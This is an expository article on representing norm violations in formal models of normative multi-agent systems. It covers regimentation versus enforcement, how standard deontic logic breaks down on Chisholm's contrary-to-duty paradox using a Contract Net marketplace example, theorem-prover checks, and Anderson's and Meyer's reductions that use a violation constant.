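# Representing Norm Violation in Formal Models of Normative Multi-Agent Systems

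## Why a model of norm-governed agents must include violations

A normative multi-agent system (NorMAS) is a system of autonomous software agents subject to explicit norms, which they can follow or break. The study of these systems is a field of computer science that borrows heavily from law and from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Researchers have used norms for coordination, security, electronic commerce and the organisation of groups of agents (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, seminar report, 2012).

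A formal model of a normative multi-agent system is a mathematical description from which one can work out what the agents can do, what they ought to do, and what follows whether or not they do it. Such a model is hard to write because it must remain consistent when it describes an agent breaking a norm, and it must specify what the agents have to do afterwards. The best-known deontic logic handles this badly, and logicians and computer scientists have proposed many alternatives.

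### Agents, norms and models

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal autonomously, meaning that it chooses its own actions. One example is a program that buys train tickets for its owner as cheaply as it can. A norm is a rule that makes some behaviour obligatory, forbidden or permitted for an agent. In a library, "return the book within three weeks" is an obligation, "do not write in the book" is a prohibition, and "you may renew the loan once" is a permission. A borrower can violate an obligation or a prohibition but not a permission, so someone who never renews a loan has violated nothing. A violation is a situation in which what happens conflicts with a norm in force.

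The field has defined normative multi-agent systems in ways that allow for violation from the start. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, recount that the participants in a 2005 workshop agreed on a definition in which agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". The participants in a follow-up seminar in 2007 agreed on another definition, which includes mechanisms to detect when agents violate or fulfil a norm.

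One of the two kinds of mathematical structure that recur in models of these systems is the transition system, a set of states joined by the actions or events that lead from one to another. For example, the action *borrow* leads from a state in which a book is on the shelf to one in which it is on loan. To add norms, the designer marks some states as violation states, in which an agent has broken a norm.

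A possible-worlds model (logicians also call it a Kripke model) is a set of states, or worlds, together with a relation R that links each world to the worlds that count as acceptable from its point of view. "It is obligatory that the book is back" is true at a world if the book is back in all the acceptable worlds linked to it. In symbols, with O for "it is obligatory that":

O(φ) is true at world s if and only if φ is true at every world t such that R(s, t).

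A Kripke model can represent a violation because a world need not be among its own acceptable alternatives. But Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, object that there is no clear correspondence between such a model and a distributed computing system. A programmer can point to the states of a program, but it is much less obvious what in the program a "deontically perfect alternative" would be.

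### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer who wants agents to follow a norm has two broad options. Regimentation means building the system so that the forbidden behaviour cannot occur. Enforcement means leaving the behaviour possible, detecting it, and responding with a sanction or a repair. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz illustrate the choice with a smart traffic system whose operator can either close a road or penalise cars that use it. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with first drawing the distinction in this technical setting, though they call the second option regulation.

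In a transition system the difference comes down to what happens to certain arrows. Grossi and his co-authors work through it with the blocks world, a standard toy environment for planning programs, in which a robot arm stacks blocks. Their arm is able to lift a block that has another block on top of it, and so to move a whole stack at once, which the designer regards as undesirable. The norm takes the form of a condition on the transition system: if the arm moves a block that is not clear, the resulting state is a violation state. To regiment the norm, the designer removes the offending transitions. For an action a, with "pre" for the conditions under which a leads to a violation, the new transition relation is

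R′(a) = R(a) − {(w, w′) : pre is true at w, and w′ is a violation state}.

After this update the arm cannot lift a stack. Regimentation leaves the ordinary textbook blocks world, in which only a clear block can move.

Enforcement leaves the transition to the violation state in the model but changes the agent's payoff for taking it. In the initial model of Grossi and colleagues, the agent gets a payoff of 1 from the forbidden move and 0 from the allowed one, so a self-interested agent will break the norm. A penalty of 2 would reduce the payoff from the forbidden move to −1, and the agent would then prefer the allowed move, though it could still make the forbidden one.

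Regimentation works well when, for example, one company writes all the agents and runs the platform on which they meet, and every forbidden act has to pass through software that can refuse it. Nobody then needs to monitor the agents or work out how large a sanction should be. The system behaves more predictably, and no harm occurs that would need repair later. Grossi and colleagues add that regimentation is conceptually the simpler method, and that policy makers often favour it because agents are limited reasoners who make mistakes. It was also the first method that designers of multi-agent systems used. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) report in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can never violate the norms in ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying electronic institutions. A logic of violation would be mostly unnecessary for a finished system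 of this kind.

The model must still include violations, mostly because the designer needs the concept when designing the system. The update above removes the transitions that end in violation states, so someone must first specify which states those are. Grossi and colleagues recommend specifying the states that the system should avoid, then deciding how to avoid them. If one method of implementing the norm fails, the designer can replace it without changing the norm.

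Regimentation cannot prevent every violation when the agents come from different parties. In a marketplace, the operator controls the platform but not the programs that buyers and sellers send to it. Noriega and colleagues describe the typical participant as one whose decisions the system cannot control, who may be malicious or incompetent, and who can enter or leave at will. The operator can regiment only events inside its own software, so nobody can stop such a seller from failing to ship goods that a buyer has paid for. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, which can ensure that an account is never overdrawn but can only regulate whether the customer writes a cheque for more than the account holds.

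Some norms also cannot be regimented for reasons that have little to do with who wrote the agents. Grossi and colleagues give the example of the norm to return library books within two weeks. Part of the reason, presumably, is that the violation is an omission, so there is no forbidden transition to delete, and the library cannot force the borrower to return the book. In other cases, the violation can be detected only after the act. If the norm forbids throwing a six with a die, the only way to block the violation in advance is to forbid throwing the die. For such cases, Grossi and colleagues suggest a "retarded precondition", where the system lets the action happen, checks the condition later, and rolls the action back if the check fails. That can work for a database update or a misplaced block, but not for goods that have already left the country or a secret that an agent has already disclosed.

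An agent sometimes does well to break a norm. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two invented examples. A driverless taxi exceeds a limit of 50 km/h because its passenger is in a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog, ordered forward by its user at a green light, moves the other way because it has detected a car running the red. A defender of regimentation could reasonably reply that such exceptions should be written into the rules. If the speed limit had a clause about medical emergencies, the taxi would break no norm, and a regimented car could obey the amended limit perfectly. This works only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. Slavkovik and colleagues doubt that it will often be enough, because they think desirable and undesirable situations can be listed exhaustively only in small, controlled environments.

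The emergency cases are probably a weaker reason to model violations than the fact that other people write the agents, but they do show that a model should record what kind of violation occurred. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of deliberate violation, each with its own response. The institution punishes an ordinary breach and waives the sanction for a justified exception. It punishes civil disobedience too, but logs it as a sign that the norm may need reform. It also punishes trolling (breaking the norm in order to be seen breaking it), but leaves it out of any discussion of reform. An institution can't respond in any of these ways if its model can't represent the violation.

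### Norms and constraints

An ordinary, or hard, constraint is a property that every state of the system must have. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, gives the example of a personnel database in which a person's age can never decrease. If the database shows an employee growing younger, the database is wrong, because no employee can do that. The paper contrasts hard constraints with soft ones, such as that an employee's salary never decreases or that a borrower returns a book within three weeks. Soft constraints can be violated, since employers sometimes cut salaries and borrowers sometimes keep books too long. A database that could not store these facts would fail at one of its purposes, which is to represent violations and signal them as violations.

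Let C stand for "the balance of the account is not negative". If C is a constraint, the description includes it as a sentence that is true in every state. If the account is overdrawn, adding that fact, ¬C, gives a description that contains both C and ¬C. No state satisfies this description, and in classical logic every sentence follows from it.

If C is a norm instead, the description contains O(C), which is compatible with ¬C. Suppose C is false at world w and true at world v, and v is the only acceptable alternative to both worlds. Then O(C) is true at w because C is true at v, and ¬C is also true at w. World w is therefore illegal but possible. Deontic logic can represent a single broken norm without difficulty, but problems arise when further norms depend on whether the agents have kept or broken the first.

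Whether a rule is a norm or a constraint depends on whether the system being modelled can make the bad state unreachable, so the same rule can be a norm in one system and a constraint in another. Meyer and colleagues list the non-negative bank balance among the soft constraints, while Noriega and colleagues treat it as a standard example of what a bank can regiment, and both are right. Noriega and colleagues remark that a norm agents were simply unable to violate would look less like a norm and more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Any requirement on a program can be described as a norm that the program ought to satisfy, but Grossi and colleagues warn that doing so makes the concept empty. A requirement should be called a norm when it is useful for the designer to reason about states in which agents fail to meet it.

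Lomuscio and Sergot explain that in electronic commerce, security and automatic negotiation, parties with competing interests program the agents, so it is unrealistic to assume that every agent will follow the protocol. An analyst who studies only correct runs learns what the protocol guarantees when all agents comply. The owner of a marketplace also wants to know which guarantees survive when some agent misbehaves, and whether a proposed sanction or safeguard would help. Lomuscio and Sergot try out their approach on the bit transmission problem, a much-studied exercise in communication over an unreliable channel. Designers of larger systems ask similar questions. Alechina and colleagues mention that in OPERA, a framework for modelling organisations of agents, a designer can check whether an organisation can still achieve its goals when some agents violate its norms.

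Jones and Sergot (1993) take the general position, to which Lomuscio and Sergot refer, that some form of deontic logic becomes necessary once one has to make explicit, and reason about, the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. It is unnecessary in a fully regimented system, where every reachable state is legal, because adding "it ought to be that C" to "C is true" gives the designer no new information about how the system will run. Once agents can deviate, what ought to be the case may differ from what is the case, so the description needs both. The argument does not establish that the logic must be any particular one, or even that it must contain an operator for obligation, since a label on violation states might be enough to mark the difference.

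Agents may need the distinction as much as designers do, because an agent must be able to represent its own violation to weigh the consequences of committing it. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) consider reasoning about violations, and about the obligations that result from them, key to analysing multi-agent systems, because an autonomous agent has to take norms into account when it decides whether to follow or violate them.

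### The running example

The Contract Net protocol is a procedure by which agents share out work, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, has standardised it. An agent that has a problem to solve, the initiator, announces the task to other agents. These bid for the task or for part of it. The initiator then notifies the agent to which it awards the contract, and that agent gets on with the job. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, consider implementations of the protocol that operate under some additional norms. Slightly simplified, the norms are these:

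1. Once the initiator has announced a task, all agents must bid.
2. If all agents bid, the initiator must award a contract.
3. If not all agents bid, the initiator must not award a contract.

The initiator announces a task, and one agent does not bid. Let p be "all agents bid" and q be "a contract is awarded". The facts therefore include ¬p.

These rules are odd for a marketplace but not absurd, since a buyer might want to compare every supplier's price before committing to any of them. Anybody who reads the three norms and hears that one agent stayed silent will conclude that this agent has done something wrong and that the initiator must now withhold the contract. Braga and his co-authors chose the case because it has the form of Chisholm's set, four sentences that seem simple but have given deontic logicians trouble since 1963.

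The duty to bid falls on the bidders and the duties about the award fall on the initiator, so one agent's failure to bid changes what another agent must do. If every bidder had bid, the initiator would have been obliged to award a contract. Because one did not, the initiator is obliged not to award one. If it does so anyway, two agents have each violated a different norm.

With n bidders there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of bidding and silence, and p is true only in the one where everyone bids. For three bidders, ¬p covers the other seven patterns, including the one in which nobody bids. A model that contains only p and q can therefore represent that somebody has broken the duty to bid, but not who. It also leaves out when bidding closes, although an agent that has not bid is in breach only after that point.

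### Five tests

The example is small enough that we can say fairly exactly which properties a good formal description of it should have. Meyer and his co-authors ask for the first two below when they observe that sets of sentences like this one are intuitively consistent and free of redundancy. The others come from what designers and institutions want to do with a model.

1. The description is consistent. The three norms and the silent agent must fit together in one model, since a marketplace could find itself in this position on any working day. Passing this test alone is cheap. A designer who deletes the third norm may well get a consistent description, but it is then a description of some other marketplace.

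2. Its norms are independent, which means that no norm in the set follows logically from the other sentences in it. If the ban on awarding a contract after incomplete bidding followed from the duty to bid, whoever drafted the rules could strike the ban out and nothing would change. In fact its removal would leave the initiator with no instruction for precisely the case that has arisen.

3. It shows who broke which norm, and when. "Something has gone wrong" is not enough for an institution that wants to sanction the silent agent and leave the others alone. If the initiator awards a contract regardless, the description should also keep its offence apart from the bidder's.

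4. It determines what is due next. After the silence, the initiator must not award a contract, and the model should yield this as a conclusion. Meyer and colleagues count the ability to specify what should happen after a violation among the main attractions of deontic logic for people who build systems. A model can fail here in two ways. It may yield no instruction at all, or it may yield so many that the initiator must both award the contract and withhold it.

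5. A repair does not erase the record of the violation. Suppose that the initiator reopens the bidding and the silent agent now submits its bid. Every agent has bid, p is true, and the initiator may have good reason to proceed. A model that stores nothing but the present state can no longer tell this history from one in which everybody bid on time, and so a marketplace that wants to exclude agents after their third late bid has nothing to count.

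## How standard deontic logic breaks down when a duty is broken

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the usual starting point for formal work on norms. It grew out of the analogy that Georg Henrik von Wright drew in 1951 between obligation and permission and necessity and possibility, which founded the modern subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontic Logic* describes SDL as the most cited and studied system of deontic logic. However, Broersen and colleagues call "standard" a misnomer, since the field no longer treats SDL as its standard, and *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) introduces it as a formalisation "beset" by paradoxes. SDL is still worth learning first, because one can say exactly how it fails on the marketplace example, and many later systems are attempts to repair that failure.

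### The axioms and the ideal worlds

SDL consists of ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ), together with two axioms and a rule for the operator O:

- K: O(φ → ψ) → (O(φ) → O(ψ)). If a conditional is obligatory and its condition is obligatory, then its consequent is obligatory too.
- D: O(φ) → ¬O(¬φ). Obligations cannot conflict.
- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, then O(φ) is a theorem.

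The arrow is the material conditional, so φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. It is therefore true whenever φ is false, whether or not ψ is true.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, including "the initiator awards a contract or does not". McNamara and Prakken's survey of the field, *Introduction*, reports that von Wright rejected the rule for this reason. Most logicians accept it for convenience, because it places SDL in a well-understood family of modal logics.

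The semantics uses the possible-worlds model described earlier and adds a condition called seriality, which corresponds to axiom D. Each world must be linked to at least one ideal world, where everything obligatory at the original world is true. If a world had no ideal worlds, every formula would be trivially true in all of them, so O(φ) and O(¬φ) would both hold.

### Deriving the contradiction

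In Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example, a man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

The marketplace has the same structure. We can call its three norms, in order, the bidding norm, the award norm and the withholding norm. As before, p is "all agents bid" and q is "a contract is awarded". Braga and colleagues encode this as O(p), O(p → q), ¬p → O(¬q) and ¬p, which follows Chisholm's English closely. "It ought to be that if he goes..." puts the whole conditional inside the "ought", while "if he does not go, he ought not..." leaves the condition outside. The contradiction takes only a few steps:

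| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(p) | bidding norm |
| 2 | O(p → q) | award norm |
| 3 | ¬p → O(¬q) | withholding norm |
| 4 | ¬p | the silent agent |
| 5 | O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)) | axiom K |
| 6 | O(p) → O(q) | modus ponens, 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O(q) | modus ponens, 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O(¬q) | modus ponens, 4 and 3 |
| 9 | O(q) → ¬O(¬q) | axiom D |
| 10 | ¬O(¬q) | modus ponens, 7 and 9 |

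Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other. In *Models of the Chisholm set*, Kjos-Hanssen (2016) puts the same result in terms of worlds. The initiator would have to both award and withhold the contract in every ideal world, so there could be no ideal world, but SDL requires one.

Line 7 uses deontic detachment, which infers a duty from another duty and an obligatory conditional. Line 8 uses factual detachment, which infers a duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition holds. Each inference looks reasonable on its own, and SDL validates both. McNamara and Prakken trace the paradox to the relation between the two.

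Suppose we leave out line 4 and keep only the three norms. Lines 1 and 2 still give O(q), hence ¬O(¬q), and the withholding norm then yields p. So the rules of the marketplace logically imply that all agents bid. The designer wrote a norm that agents can break, but combined with the other two, it becomes a hard constraint.

### The other three encodings

An obvious response is to blame the encoding, which treats two similar conditional norms differently. According to McNamara and Prakken, Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn argued in 1985 that both conditionals should have the same logical form. Kjos-Hanssen, crediting José Carmo and Jones, reasons that otherwise a sentence's form would depend on what happens to be a duty. If the marketplace repealed the bidding norm, the withholding norm would no longer be a contrary-to-duty obligation, even though its wording had not changed.

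Each conditional can go inside O or outside it, which gives four encodings in all.

If both conditionals are placed inside the obligation operator, the withholding norm becomes O(¬p → ¬q), which follows from the bidding norm O(p) alone. The formula p → (¬p → ¬q) is a tautology, so necessitation gives O(p → (¬p → ¬q)). K turns this into O(p) → O(¬p → ¬q), and modus ponens with O(p) gives O(¬p → ¬q).

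If both norms are written with their conditions outside the obligation operator, the award norm becomes p → O(q), which is redundant because it follows from ¬p. If only the withholding norm's condition is moved inside the operator, both norms are redundant.

All three encodings are consistent, because a model of each needs only an actual world where someone stays silent and a suitable ideal world where everyone bids. The last column of the table shows what each encoding implies about the initiator's duty after the silence.

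| Award norm | Withholding norm | Consistent? | Independent? | Initiator's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(p → q) | ¬p → O(¬q) | no | yes | award and withhold |
| O(p → q) | O(¬p → ¬q) | yes | no: the withholding norm follows from the bidding norm | award |
| p → O(q) | ¬p → O(¬q) | yes | no: the award norm follows from the silence | withhold |
| p → O(q) | O(¬p → ¬q) | yes | no: both conditional norms follow | none |

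No row has "yes" in both columns. The four sentences in the first row are independent even though together they are inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Independence requires only that no sentence follow from the other three, and here any three are consistent and imply the negation of the fourth.

The redundancy matters because the redundant norm follows regardless of its content. O(p) implies O(¬p → ψ) for every ψ, so the encoding with both conditionals inside O also implies O(¬p → q), which means it ought to be that if somebody stays silent, the initiator awards a contract. A drafter could replace the withholding norm with its opposite and obtain a logically equivalent description. The encoding also implies only one duty for the initiator, O(q), which is the wrong one.

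The encoding with both conditionals outside O is the best of the four. It yields the right instruction for the initiator, and the award norm becomes redundant only when somebody fails to bid. Until then, it does not follow from anything else. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, prefer this form for conditional norms because it lets one infer an actual duty from a fact and a conditional norm.

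But this encoding has a fault that the table does not show. It yields O(p) and O(¬q), which SDL combines into O(p ∧ ¬q), so that ideally all agents bid and the initiator awards nothing. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. The marketplace case is arguably worse than odd, because it conflicts with the purpose of the award norm. If the designer asserts the three norms at every world, not just the actual one, the initiator violates a duty to award a contract even in the supposedly ideal world.

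### Why rearranging the formulas does not help

The relation R in an SDL model only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal. Contrary-to-duty obligations, as van der Torre and Tan put it, refer to sub-ideal circumstances, so representing them requires ranking non-ideal worlds. In the marketplace, the best outcome is that everyone bids and the initiator awards a contract. If someone stays silent, withholding the contract is better than awarding it. With a silent agent, neither world is ideal, and nothing in the model makes one better than the other.

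Could a more careful choice of ideal worlds get around this? There are few options, so we can go through them:

- If all the ideal worlds are ones where everyone bids and the initiator awards a contract, then O(p) holds as it should, but so does O(q).
- If they are all ones where someone stays silent and the initiator withholds, then O(¬q) holds as it should, but so does O(¬p). Silence has become a duty, and the silent agent has violated nothing.
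- If they include some of each, then neither O(p) nor O(¬q) holds.

To make O(p) and O(¬q) both true, the designer must choose only worlds where everyone bids and nobody gets a contract, which is the pragmatic oddity again. This argument applies to any set of SDL formulas, not just the four encodings, as long as the same O operator has to express both duties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* describe the language of "ideal" worlds as "not innocent", and the entry itself uses "acceptable" instead. Calling the worlds acceptable makes the second option above more tempting, since withholding is certainly the acceptable thing to do after a silence, but that option still erases the violation. Standard deontic logic lacks a ranking of the non-ideal worlds, or some other way to pick out the best of them. Logics of dyadic (conditional) obligation supply one.

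Another response is to keep the literal encoding and drop axiom D, which makes the four sentences consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article finds this a poor solution, because O(q) ∧ O(¬q) is still derivable and the original story does not seem to contain a dilemma. The pragmatic oddity also remains. In any logic that keeps K and necessitation, one such conflict makes everything obligatory, which leaves the initiator no better off than contradictory rules would.

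Weakening K creates a different problem because it removes an inference that is also useful when nobody has done anything wrong. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* builds on Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic, which allows conflicts. Each world in this logic has a collection of sets of worlds, and φ is obligatory if the set of worlds where φ is true belongs to that collection. The collection can contain two sets without containing their intersection, so O(q) no longer follows from O(p) and O(p → q), and the literal encoding is consistent. But even if every agent bids, the initiator's duty to award a contract does not follow from O(p → q).

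### Testing the encodings by machine

Anyone can check four short sentences for consistency and independence by hand. Real rule sets are much longer, and Furbach and colleagues point out that their consistency is then hard to judge. They translated SDL into the description logic ALC, a formalism for knowledge bases about concepts and the relations between them, instead of writing a new prover for SDL. O(φ) becomes ∀r.φ, meaning that everything related by r falls under φ, and the seriality condition becomes an axiom that everything has at least one r-successor. A further polynomial-time translation produces input for the theorem prover Hyper.

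One variant of Chisholm's set concerns an agent who ought not to steal but does. Of three encodings tried, the prover Hyper can show that the literal one is inconsistent and that each of the other two contains a redundant norm. To test whether a norm is independent, the user replaces it with its negation and checks for inconsistency. If the result is inconsistent, the norm followed from the rest. In the marketplace example, with both conditionals inside O, the negated withholding norm requires an ideal world where someone stays silent and the initiator awards a contract anyway. The bidding norm excludes every such world, so the prover would report an inconsistency, which would show that the withholding norm is redundant.

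Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, cover all four encodings using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). They define the semantics of SDL inside higher-order logic rather than translating formulas one by one. A proposition becomes a function from worlds to truth values, and O becomes truth at all linked worlds. K and necessitation are then theorems, and adding seriality gives D. One companion tool searches for proofs and another, Nitpick, searches for models and counterexamples. The results for Chisholm's own sentences match every row of the table above.

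They also describe a check on whether Jones's staying at home follows from his three obligations. Nitpick showed that it does not by finding a model with three worlds, in all of which Jones goes and tells his neighbours. As one would hope, the norms do not force anybody to break them.

Benzmüller and colleagues state their verdicts for a "designated world", which matters to anyone repeating the test. The silence (¬p) is a fact about the actual world only. If a user enters ¬p as true at every world, it contradicts O(p), because the bidding norm needs an ideal world where p is true. This input error would make even a single broken norm look inconsistent, though SDL itself is not at fault.

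These machine tests confirm results that logicians had already proved by hand, so they add little to the case against SDL. They are more useful to designers, who can run the same two checks on a rule set too long to check by eye. The checks cannot show whether a formula means what its drafter intended. For example, the encoding with both conditionals inside O passes the consistency check but still implies that the initiator should award the contract.

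### A defence of SDL and its limits

Kjos-Hanssen remarks that Chisholm's set is a paradox only for someone who considers SDL correct, and suggests calling it "Chisholm's problem" instead. One can also defend SDL as a sound logic of what is ideally the case. On this reading, O(q) is true and harmless even after the silence, since ideally all the agents would have bid and the initiator would have awarded a contract. K and D are also hard to object to, because whatever follows from things that hold in all ideal worlds also holds in all ideal worlds, and no ideal world contains a contradiction. The contradiction arises when people also use O to express what an agent should do after a duty has been broken.

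SDL may well be enough for a designer who is comparing ethical codes on the assumption that agents will comply. In a second example from Furbach and colleagues, no agent breaks a duty. One hospital robot can terminate a patient's life support, and another can delay pain medication. They compare four ethical codes to see which guarantees the best outcome, which in SDL means that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world. They find that only one of the codes ensures this.

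But if O means "ideally", this defence leaves SDL unable to express the withholding norm, because the duty to withhold the contract is not an ideal one. The usual remedy is a second operator. McNamara and Prakken credit Jones and Pörn with the proposal that deontic detachment yields what should ideally be the case, while factual detachment yields what should be the case in the actual circumstances. "Ideally the initiator awards a contract" and "actually the initiator must withhold it" are then compatible. De Boer and Gabbay take a related route in *Two Dimensional Standard Deontic Logic*. They extend SDL with a second dimension and claim that this overcomes many of its difficulties with contrary-to-duty sets, including Chisholm's.

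The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article raises two objections to a later system by Carmo and Jones, which has separate operators for ideal and actual duties. One is that "ought" does not seem ambiguous in ordinary English. This matters less for software, where a designer can stipulate two operators. The other, which is harder to avoid, is that an agent needs to know which duty to act on, because it cannot fulfil both. The initiator has to act on its actual duty, but SDL lacks the operator for actual duties, which is the part of the system that guides agents after a violation.

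The distinction between ideal and actual duties also does not cover every case. McNamara and Prakken discuss the paradox of the gentle murderer, which James Forrester published in 1984. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently, and he does kill her. Killing her gently implies killing her, so SDL yields a duty to kill her, which contradicts his duty not to. McNamara and Prakken doubt that the distinction helps here, since the duty not to kill seems as actual as the duty to be gentle.

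A marketplace could have a rule of the same form, which forbids late bids and requires an agent that bids late to mark its bid as late. Submitting a marked late bid entails bidding late, so if the operator for actual duties obeys K and necessitation, the late agent has an actual duty to bid late. The marketplace would then be fining the agent for an act that the agent had a duty to perform.

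## Violation as a proposition in the model

Standard deontic logic has no single sentence for "a violation has occurred", so a reader has to infer a violation by comparing O(p) with ¬p. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed adding such a sentence to the language and defining obligation in terms of it. His definition alone does not resolve the marketplace example, but a later version that applies it to actions does.

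### Anderson's reduction

Anderson started from the logic of necessity and possibility. In this logic □φ ("necessarily φ") is true at a world if φ is true at every world that is possible from it, and ◇φ ("possibly φ") is true if φ is true at one or more of them. He added a constant V for a bad state of affairs, in which somebody has violated the rules. John-Jules Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), summarises the idea: φ is obligatory if its non-fulfilment implies V. Modern authors often take "implies" to mean necessary implication, which gives

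O(φ) = □(¬φ → V).

By the same scheme, φ is forbidden if □(φ → V) and permitted if ◇(φ ∧ ¬V), meaning that φ can be true without a violation.

The box is essential because if O(φ) were the material conditional ¬φ → V, every true sentence would be obligatory, since a conditional with a false condition is true. Anderson himself argued in 1967 for relevant implication, which requires the condition to have some bearing on the consequence. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, leaves the choice of implication open and describes a family of systems in which O(A) means e ⇒ A, where e stands for "the good thing" and ⇒ for the chosen implication.

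With necessary implication, most of standard deontic logic follows from the definition:

- Necessitation. If φ is a theorem, ¬φ is false everywhere, so ¬φ → V is true everywhere.
- K. Suppose O(φ → ψ) and O(φ), and take any possible world where ψ is false. If φ is true there, then φ → ψ is false, so V holds. If φ is false there, V holds because φ was obligatory. So V holds wherever ψ is false, which is O(ψ).
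- D. Suppose O(φ) and O(¬φ). Then V holds wherever φ is false and wherever φ is true, so □V.

The last of these is not yet a contradiction. Deriving axiom D requires the further assumption ◇¬V, that a violation is avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke-Style Semantics for Kd* imposes the same condition by requiring every world to have access to at least one world where all the demands of the norms are met. In the marketplace, this means that the agents must be able to complete a round of bidding without anyone breaking a rule. If they could not, everything would be both obligatory and forbidden, as in SDL at a world with access to no ideal worlds.

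The definition looks circular as a philosophical account of obligation, since V means that somebody has broken an obligation. This matters less to a designer, who decides in which states V is true. The designer can also infer V from O(p) and ¬p, which SDL does not allow, provided that whatever is necessary is also true. Other rules can then mention V in their conditions.

Chisholm's set is still inconsistent here, because the derivation of the contradiction in SDL used only K, D and propositional logic, all of which still hold. Anderson's V divides worlds into two classes, as the relation R does in SDL, and two are too few to represent Chisholm's set consistently.

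### Actions that lead to violation

Meyer's proposal of 1988 was to keep V and change the logic around it. He thought that Anderson and von Wright had left it unclear whether deontic operators apply to states of affairs or to actions, since both wrote propositions but often chose acts as their examples. Meyer used dynamic logic, a formalism for reasoning about programs, which keeps the two apart. If α is an action, [α]φ means that φ is true after α, however one performs it, and ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one way of performing α leads to φ. With ~α for not doing α, his definitions are:

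- α is forbidden if doing it leads to violation: F(α) = [α]V.
- α is permitted if it is not forbidden: P(α) = ⟨α⟩¬V.
- α is obligatory if not doing it leads to violation: O(α) = F(~α) = [~α]V.

*Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares Meyer's definition of "forbidden" with a stricter one, in which an action is forbidden if at least one way of performing it leads to a violation, and finds that both have implausible theorems. In the marketplace, Meyer's definition permits awarding a contract as long as some way of awarding it breaks no rule, even if every other way does. The stricter definition forbids bidding itself if agents can bid late.

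"Not doing α" also needs a definition. Meyer lets an action such as *bid* stand for every course of events whose first step includes bidding, whatever else happens then or later. The action *~bid* stands for the courses of events whose first step does not include it. Not doing "α and then β" means either not doing α, or doing α and then not doing β. This gives the law

O(α; β) ↔ O(α) ∧ [α]O(β),

where the semicolon means "and then". An obligation to do two things in order is an obligation to do the first, together with an obligation to do the second once one has done the first.

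### The marketplace before and after the silence

Let *bid* be the joint action in which all agents bid, and *award* the initiator's action of awarding a contract. The three norms become:

| Norm | In deontic terms | In terms of V |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding norm | O(bid) | [~bid]V |
| Award norm | [bid]O(award) | [bid][~award]V |
| Withholding norm | [~bid]F(award) | [~bid][award]V |

A model needs only seven states, one for the announcement and the others for what can happen after it:

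| What has happened since the announcement | V | What is due next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | no | all agents bid |
| all bid | no | the initiator awards a contract |
| someone stayed silent | yes | the initiator awards nothing |
| all bid, contract awarded | no | |
| all bid, no contract | yes | |
| someone stayed silent, contract awarded | yes | |
| someone stayed silent, no contract | no | |

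The description is consistent because the duty to award and the duty to withhold never hold in the same state. In SDL, both could be derived at the same world. Here the duty to award holds only after everybody has bid, the duty to withhold holds only after somebody has not, and the duty to bid holds in the state before either. The norms are also independent, because each accounts for a different "yes" in the table, and changing that entry to "no" makes only that norm false.

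The formalization omits one of Chisholm's four sentences, and Meyer concedes that somebody might object. Dynamic logic describes what would result if an action took place, but it cannot express that an action actually takes place. A user of the model represents the silence by moving to the third row of the table and checking what is due there.

The last row is odd because it contains no violation even though an agent stayed silent. If the designer corrects this by keeping V true once an agent has broken the bidding norm, then awarding and withholding after the silence both lead to a state with V. Both are therefore forbidden, and the initiator has no instruction it can follow. The withholding norm also becomes redundant, because it now follows from the bidding norm.

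A seemingly harmless simplification of Meyer's logic has the same effect. An action stands for every course of events that begins with it, so "α" covers the same courses of events as "α, or α and then β". If the second expression could replace the first in a formula, F(α) would imply F(α; β) for every β. A forbidden silence would then make everything that follows it forbidden. Meyer blocks the replacement by testing for V immediately after the last step the action specifies. He reports that Anglberger in 2008 studied a version without this safeguard and found that it could not treat contrary-to-duty obligations properly, and that adding a dynamic version of axiom D left no possible action forbidden. The safeguard makes the logic less elegant. For instance, "φ holds after α-or-β" is no longer always equivalent to "φ holds after α and φ holds after β". Later authors often avoid this complication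 by allowing negation only on single actions, which is enough for the marketplace.

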